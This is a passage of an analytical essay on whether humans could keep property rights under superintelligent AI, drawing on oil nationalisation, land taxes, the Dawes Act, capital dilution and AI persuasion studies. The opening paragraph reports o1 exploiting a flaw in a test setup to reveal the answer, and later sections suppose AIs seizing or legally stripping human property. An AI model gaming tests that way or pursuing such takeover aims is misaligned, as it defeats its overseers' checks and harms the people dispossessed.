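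He also expects at least some AIs to want all the energy they can get. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. He cites o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, as an early sign of this ambition. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test's setup and used it to start the program with a command that revealed the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy. The commercial pressure to replace unambitious AIs is a better reason to expect it.

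The essay also appeared on the discussion site LessWrong under the title *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One reader there objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, not for a gift. The reader instead imagined that you start a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your wishes and grows it until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him for a pension of $77 a year. The reader thought the real Arnault would agree, but accepted that a superintelligence might not.

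Other people respond differently to someone who refuses to give than to someone who steals. Nobody punishes Arnault for keeping his $77, but if he stole $77 from you, he might face prosecution, and his business partners would wonder what else he had stolen. The theft would be a foolish risk for such a small sum.

The same could be true of AIs. For a share as small as Earth's sunlight, the break-even risk at a discount rate of 5 per cent is about 1 in 44 billion a year. If taking that share worried other AI owners at all, AIs as a group would do better to leave it alone. But a single AI that controlled the whole Sun would have no other owners to alarm, so even the smallest share would be worth taking.

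Readers commenting on Yudkowsky's essay debated what other AIs would conclude from how one AI treated humans. One asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out, since humans are in a sense the parents of AI. Another answered that betraying someone who always cooperates and can't hit back doesn't show how you treat your equals. A third pointed out that any AI that might one day look equally helpless would still become more wary.

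Some readers suggested that an AI might spare humanity in case it later met alien AIs, or in case it was living in a simulation designed to test how it treated its creators. If it would lose everything by failing the test, even a one-in-a-billion chance of being tested would outweigh the value of Earth's sunlight. However, equally remote possibilities could favour taking the sunlight, such as the chance that humans left with land and computers would one day build a rival AI. Because the sunlight would be worth so little to the AI, its decision could depend on guesses that nobody can check.

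Sparing Earth might also require AIs to give up more than Yudkowsky's fraction implies. One reader noted that the collectors around the Sun would give off waste heat, so Earth would need shielding as well as a gap in the collectors. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that computers could use this mass as well as the light. To spare Earth, AIs that wanted to dismantle the Sun would have to leave it intact or supply Earth with artificial light.

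### Oil companies and the size of the prize

Oil offers some evidence on whether owners are safer when there is less to take, because its price changes sharply while the owners stay the same. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments were more likely to seize foreign-owned oil companies when prices were high and when political institutions were weak. This held even when they compared each country only with itself at other times.

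VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism* summarises an earlier version of their study, which counted 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and nationalisations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Pressure on foreign companies grew when prices rose again in the 2000s. In June 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars in Venezuela.

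A government could instead set a tax that rises with the oil price, which would collect much of the windfall and still give companies a reason to invest. But such a tax has to be self-enforcing, like the agreements with foreign investors that Thomas and Worrall modelled.

A government gains from seizing output only when the output is large compared with the future tax revenue it would lose. Suppose a company's oil field produces 100 a year and pays the government 20, like the mine in the earlier example. With a discount factor of 0.9, a government that seizes the output gains 80 now and loses future payments worth 180, so it leaves the company alone. If the price triples for one year, the government gains 240 and still loses only 180, so it seizes the output. If the price triples permanently, the future payments it would lose are worth 540, so it again leaves the company alone.

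The oil evidence therefore shows that owners are in more danger when their assets suddenly become valuable, as the woman's land might if somebody planned a data centre next door, but not that owners are safe because their share is always small. The comparison is also limited because the oil companies had expertise that governments wanted for future production, and she has none.

*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) reached a similar result with different data, on when 62 oil-producing countries founded majority-state-owned oil companies between 1945 and 2005. When the oil price rose from its average to three standard deviations above it, an extreme spike, the yearly probability of nationalisation rose from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If prices stayed that high for ten years, the chance of nationalisation in that time would be about 34 per cent, compared with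 about 10 per cent at average prices.

Mahdavi also found that countries were more likely to nationalise their oil the year after several others had done so, perhaps because foreign governments then seemed less likely to retaliate. This supports the idea that robbing one owner makes similar owners less secure, though Mahdavi acknowledges that the data can't firmly establish causation. The owners at risk were other oil companies, and Mahdavi did not look at whether governments also became more likely to take farms or shops.

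Iran nationalised its oil in 1951 even though prices were low. Mahdavi attributes this partly to resentment that Britain was getting more of the profits than Iran. Saudi Arabia, which shared profits almost equally with the United States, did not nationalise its oil until the 1970s. If AIs came to resent paying dividends to people who did no work, they might stop paying even when the amounts were small.

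The threat of force also deterred seizure. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, argue that a credible military threat made seizure infeasible before the world oil order changed around the early 1970s. This slightly overstates the case, since Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938 and Iran in 1951. But Iran then faced a British-led boycott, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow its prime minister. The woman has no foreign power to protect her property.

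### Why some small groups are left alone

The Amish, a Christian group who avoid much modern technology and refuse to fight, might seem to show that powerful societies tolerate small, harmless minorities. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and many own expensive farmland that their neighbours could easily seize.

The Amish are productive farmers and craftspeople, though, and the general law that protects everybody else's land also protects theirs.

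They also have some special exemptions, which are easier to explain by their small numbers. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, over about $300 of unpaid Social Security tax. Byler objected to the tax because the Amish look after their own old people. The seizure caused a public outcry, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish who gave up their right to benefits. The government lost little money, because there were few Amish and it no longer owed them pensions. Sympathy also helped, and AI agents might not feel any for a human in a similar position.

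Another comparison comes from the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, where one reader pointed out that some tiny countries have little or no army, yet their neighbours don't invade them. The reader thought this was because war usually costs more than trade, even for a much stronger side.

Being a small prize probably did help in some cases. In 1866, during its war with Austria, Prussia annexed the rich banking city of Frankfurt and made it pay nearly 6 million guilders. Liechtenstein had sided with Austria too, but it was poor, mountainous and far from Prussia. It kept its independence and abolished its army two years later. Its location may have mattered as much as its poverty, since Prussia would have struggled to hold territory between Austria and Switzerland.

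A strong neighbour may also be able to get what it wants without taking over. In 1962 France set up customs checks around Monaco because French citizens were living there to avoid tax. Monaco survived as a state only by giving in the next year, after which most French people who had recently moved there had to pay French income tax.

Rules between states also matter. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states often disappeared through conquest before 1945 but hardly ever have since. This changed because other countries, especially the United States, responded differently to conquest, not because small countries became less tempting.

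In August 1990 Iraq, deep in debt, seized Kuwait and its oil. Kuwait was a small part of the world economy but a huge prize for Iraq, and other countries would have borne most of the wider damage. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. It wanted both to uphold the rule against conquest and to keep Kuwait's oil out of Saddam Hussein's hands. A poorer Kuwait would have been less likely to be invaded, but fewer countries might have come to its defense.

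## Losing property without a seizure

Everyone could see what Iraq had done to Kuwait, which made it easier for other countries to agree on a response. But people can lose their property while everyone obeys the law, and other owners may then see nothing to respond to. Taxes could take the income from the woman's flat and fund, or a new law could turn them into a kind of property she couldn't manage. Her fund could shrink relative to everyone else's, or somebody could talk her into signing it away.

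### Taxing land at its value to machines

In an online debate about human property rights, J Bostock asked what would happen if AIs were radical Georgists. Georgists follow Henry George, a nineteenth-century American writer who wanted to replace other taxes with a tax on land value. Bostock's flat could hold several hundred server racks, so a tax based on the land's value to AIs might be far more than a human owner could pay. Bostock added that AIs might tax atoms directly, including the carbon in people's bodies.

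A tax can make land worthless to its owner without touching the title. The price of a plot depends on how much of its income the owner gets to keep. If the rental value is R a year, the tax is T a year and investors want a yearly return of r, the price is

(R − T)/r.

Suppose R is 10,000 and r is 5 per cent:

| Yearly tax | Income the owner keeps | Price of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
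| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the tax on a plot is 10,000, the owner is still listed in the land register, and she can still live there or leave the plot to her children. But the tax is as much as a tenant would pay in rent, so nobody would pay her anything for the title.

In Bostock's example, AIs also push up the rental value. Suppose the land under the woman's flat is worth 10,000 a year for housing and 200,000 a year to a data centre, and the government taxes its rental value in the most profitable use. A 10 per cent tax would come to 20,000 a year and might force her to sell, but she would get 3.6 million for the land. If the tax took the full 200,000, she would have to leave with nothing. She loses her home in both cases, but only the higher tax amounts to expropriation.

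Roko, arguing the other side, replied that people could own index funds or scarce commodities such as gold, which should gain value as the economy grows. Ideally, the value of the funds would rise faster than a land tax, unless land was especially scarce. Bostock agreed that people would be fine if the rules stayed the same, but doubted that 8 trillion AIs doing all the work would keep such rules for the benefit of 8 billion people. The AIs could vote to raise taxes on land or atoms until humans died out.

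Roko answered with a version of the precedent argument, that others could then use the same trick on the AIs. In Roko's view, property is secure when nobody knows who will be powerful next, and when agents either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. Bostock asked how large those gains would have to be, and how much AIs would really specialise.

I think Roko's answer is weaker for land taxes than for open robbery. AIs that owned land would oppose a tax that wiped out its value, but AIs that owned chips and rented their land could gain if the government used the revenue to cut taxes on chips. Many economists like land taxes because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so the tax needn't discourage production. A tax on carbon in living bodies could be written without naming any group, and no AI would have to pay it.

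Much also depends on who gets the revenue. Many Georgists want to share it equally. If humans alone received it, the tax would work like a pension. If 8 trillion AIs each got the same payment as a human, humans together would get about 0.1 per cent of it.

Constitutions can limit such taxes. Since 1978 California's constitution has capped the basic property tax at 1 per cent of assessed value, and that value can rise by at most 2 per cent a year until the property changes hands. Under that rule, a data centre's interest in the woman's land would hardly affect her tax bill. Courts are usually more willing to limit how governments collect a tax than how high they set it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled for Geraldine Tyler, whose county had sold her flat for $40,000 to collect a tax debt of about $15,000 and kept the difference. The court held that the county couldn't keep more than she owed,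 but it didn't question the tax or the sale.

### Turning reservations into private plots

Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the US government gave many Indigenous people private plots of land, the kind of property settlers valued most. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* reports that Indigenous landholdings then fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres.

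The act let the president divide a reservation the tribe had held in common into plots for individuals and families, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government could then buy the "surplus" land and sell it to settlers. Tribes lost about 60 million acres this way, often the most productive land. The government held legal title to the plots in trust for 25 years, during which the owners couldn't sell without its approval and the states couldn't tax the land.

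Congress gradually weakened this protection. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited land. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior end the trust early for anyone he judged "competent". He did this by issuing a fee patent, which gave the owner full title. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, and the state could tax it. The Foundation attributes the loss of another 27 million acres to these and similar changes.

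The government issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, about 10,000 of them without the owners' consent, according to McMillen's *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (2025). Some owners mortgaged their land to pay the new taxes, fell behind on the mortgage and had to sell. Others lost the land at a tax auction. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who didn't want her patent, had no money for the taxes and owed other debts. "What else could I do?" she asked in a statement signed with her thumbprint.

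Officials knew about the danger early. In 1908 the Indian Office found that 60 per cent of the people with fee patents had already lost their land. In 1912 one of its agents said that applying for a patent seemed to be evidence of incompetence, because an owner could use trust land the same way without paying tax on it. Fraud made things worse. At the Otoe agency, two officials worked with a land dealer to get about two dozen people to apply for patents, vouched for their competence and charged them for the service.

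Settlers had no reason to fear that they would be next, because they already held their land with full title and paid tax on it. The policy put Indigenous owners under the same rules. The precedent argument depends on onlookers noticing a breach of the rules that protect them, but settlers saw those rules being extended to more people.

AIs could cause the woman a similar loss. Suppose a law replaced ordinary shares with assets whose owners had to confirm their claims every hour and answer demands for extra payments within seconds. AIs could do this easily, but she might lose her fund the first night she slept through a demand. The AIs that owned such assets would see it as a rule they also followed every hour.

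The courts offered some protection against forced patents. Three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their patents and wouldn't pay the taxes. In 1923 an appeals court largely agreed that the trust's promise of tax exemption was a property right the government couldn't take without consent. But Charles Burke, the commissioner of Indian affairs, decided that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had given up that right. As McMillen points out, this put the burden on owners to prove they hadn't consented. The ruling therefore did little for people like Tsomah, who had complied because officials told them they had to.

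Trusts worked better where they lasted. Owners still can't sell trust land without federal approval, and the land is exempt from state and local tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2025). The Bureau of Indian Affairs counts about 10 million acres of individually owned land still in trust.

This protection has a large economic cost. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare neighbouring plots on reservations. Plots with full title were 13 per cent more likely to be developed than trust plots and had 35 per cent more land under cultivation. After several generations of inheritance, a single trust plot can also have hundreds of owners, which makes it hard to use. A ban on selling shares, like the one Growiec and colleagues favour, might similarly stop people from moving into better investments.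 Owners also depend on the trustee to protect their property, and the department that held Indigenous land in trust issued the forced patents.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

In his 2024 essay, Beren Millidge argues that even if AIs respect all property rights, the owners of existing capital can't capture everything that new capital earns. Index funds mostly hold established companies, but during rapid change much of the growth comes from new ones. Successful new firms may need little outside money because they can reinvest their profits. Managers also know far more about their firms than investors do, which makes it easier to divert company assets to themselves, a practice known as tunnelling.

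Even a small leak adds up. If humans start with everything and lose 1 per cent of their remaining share in each round of growth, they keep

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent, after 100 rounds. Their share halves about every 69 rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so the same decline takes fewer years.

However, the result depends on what humans lose each year. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and humans lose only 1 per cent of those earnings, they still own about 95 per cent of everything after 100 years. If they lose half of the earnings, they own about 9 per cent. Millidge thinks the owners of old capital probably kept less than half of the new value in the Industrial Revolution and keep less than half today, so the second case is closer to his view.

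Spending has the same effect as leakage. Suppose humans own 90 units of capital and AIs own 10, all of it earning 5 per cent a year. AIs reinvest everything they earn, while humans live on half of what they earn and reinvest the rest:

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 1,063 | 1,315 | 45% |
| 200 | 12,561 | 172,926 | 7% |

Human wealth grows about 140-fold in two centuries while the human share falls from 90 per cent to 7. If the number of people stays the same, each can buy far more food, clothes and medicine than before. Millidge accepts that nearly everyone could become very rich this way, but he mainly worries that humans would lose control of the future.

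A falling share does make people poorer in anything that growth can't produce more of, such as land. After 100 years in this example, human incomes are 12 times as high but total wealth is 24 times as high. If rents rise in line with total wealth, a tenant who used to spend a quarter of her income on rent now spends half. After 200 years, rent on the same home is more than three times her income. The woman owns her flat, so higher rents wouldn't affect her directly. But a tax on the land's rental value would make her pay like a tenant, so dilution and land taxes are more dangerous together than separately.

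Dilution breaks no rules, so no owner would take it as a warning of robbery. Newer AIs would dilute the holdings of older ones in the same way. People can slow the dilution by saving more, or by holding funds that also invest in young companies. A law could go further and require every new company to give a public fund a few per cent of its shares. AIs would have to accept this as a tax on new companies, and people would need the political power to pass the law.

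### What Britain's aristocrats kept

Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracies of Europe, which entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics. Factories and railways offered much higher returns than farmland. Because landowners competed for tenants, they couldn't charge industrialists the full amount a site was worth to them. Within 100 to 200 years, aristocrats went from ruling their countries to being minor players at best.

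They often stayed rich, though, at least in Britain. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses records of the estates that hereditary peers left when they died. It finds no decline during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, when land lost much of its value, and dates the serious decline from the Second World War. The Conversation puts the average estate, in today's money, at more than £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the war and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These figures leave out wealth in family trusts. On average, peers stayed among the richest 1 per cent throughout.

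They lost far more relative to the economy. British output per person grew roughly fivefold over the century, so an average estate that fell from £20 million to £15 million shrank by about 85 per cent compared with average income. This supports Millidge's claim about relative power, but not a prediction that owners whose share is diluted end up poor.

The comparison calls for caution. New peerages went to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed families, which hid part of the decline between the wars. Britain also treated its aristocrats better than Russia or eastern Germany did. The fall to £5 million was an absolute loss, which a peer could survive more easily than someone with a modest pension. Taxes probably explain much of the loss, since the top rate of death duty reached 80 per cent in 1949. Peers were not exempt, but they had good lawyers, and many protected part of their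 wealth by giving it away early or putting it in trusts.

### Agreeing to a bad deal

AIs could also get human property by being better at bargaining. They could write contracts that people don't understand, lobby for laws that favour AIs, or persuade owners to sell cheaply.

English landowners gained much from better access to lawmakers. Between 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land into private fields. An act usually needed the support of the people who owned most of the land, so a few large owners could outvote a whole village. Villagers with a legal right to the common got plots, but many couldn't afford to fence them and sold them. Those who had grazed a cow there only by custom usually got nothing. Enclosure probably raised farm output, and living standards eventually rose for everyone, but these gains did little for people who had already lost their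 living.

Today's AI is very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could get people to give away real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus, had a text conversation, and could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

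In an analysis of 2,888 people, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' effect of 6.6 pence. When the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

This is only modest evidence about savings. The participants were giving a small sum they had just received to a charity most people approve of, in a study they had chosen to join. Someone asked for £100,000 will probably hesitate, ask a relative or end the conversation. But the fact that the effect faded is less reassuring than it seems, because the charity kept the money. An AI that wanted the woman's fund would only have to keep her persuaded until she signed.

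The same is true of votes. In the group's earlier experiments on political issues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to various groups of humans. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a human-led state that wanted to tax away private savings could time its persuasion for the week of a referendum.

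Other owners would have little reason to object to a sale the woman had agreed to. They rely on courts to enforce contracts, so upholding a bad bargain might even make them feel safer. Weaker AIs might object, because stronger ones could outwit them too. They might support rules such as the one a US appeals court applied in 1965 to a furniture shop in Washington, D.C. The shop's small print let it take back everything a customer had bought there on credit if she missed a payment on one item. The court held that judges could refuse to enforce terms that were grossly unfair to someone with no real choice.

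### An adviser loyal to the owner

The woman could have her own AI to read contracts, deal with other AIs, and answer demands while she slept. It could also object in time to an unlawful tax or a forced change of title, which most owners of forced patents did not do.

The persuasion experiments suggest that an adviser could also help by checking every claim and showing her only the few that matter. In one experiment, an AI limited to short messages written at human speed did no better than coached champion debaters. Its usual advantage seems to come largely from the number of factual claims it can make, true or not, and participants were bad at noticing the false ones.

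Her adviser might not need to be as clever as the AI on the other side. She already has a home and an income, so she needs few deals, and the adviser could refuse anything outside a short list of ordinary transactions. A trust could make this binding by requiring an independent trustee's approval and a delay of several months before any large sale. She would then be harder to cheat, but, like the owners of trust land, she might also miss good investments.

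Such an adviser is useful only if it acts in her interest. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. A company that supplied her adviser could make it slightly overrate the company's own investments, and she would find this very hard to detect. OpenAI's wallet makes the user approve each transaction, which protects her from an adviser that spends without permission but not from one that persuades her to approve. Two advisers from rival companies would be safer, unless both ran on the same model or answered to the same government.

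The law could make AI advisers owe their clients the duty of loyalty that trustees owe to beneficiaries. Some AIs might also want such a law, because an AI bargaining with stronger ones would need an adviser it could trust.
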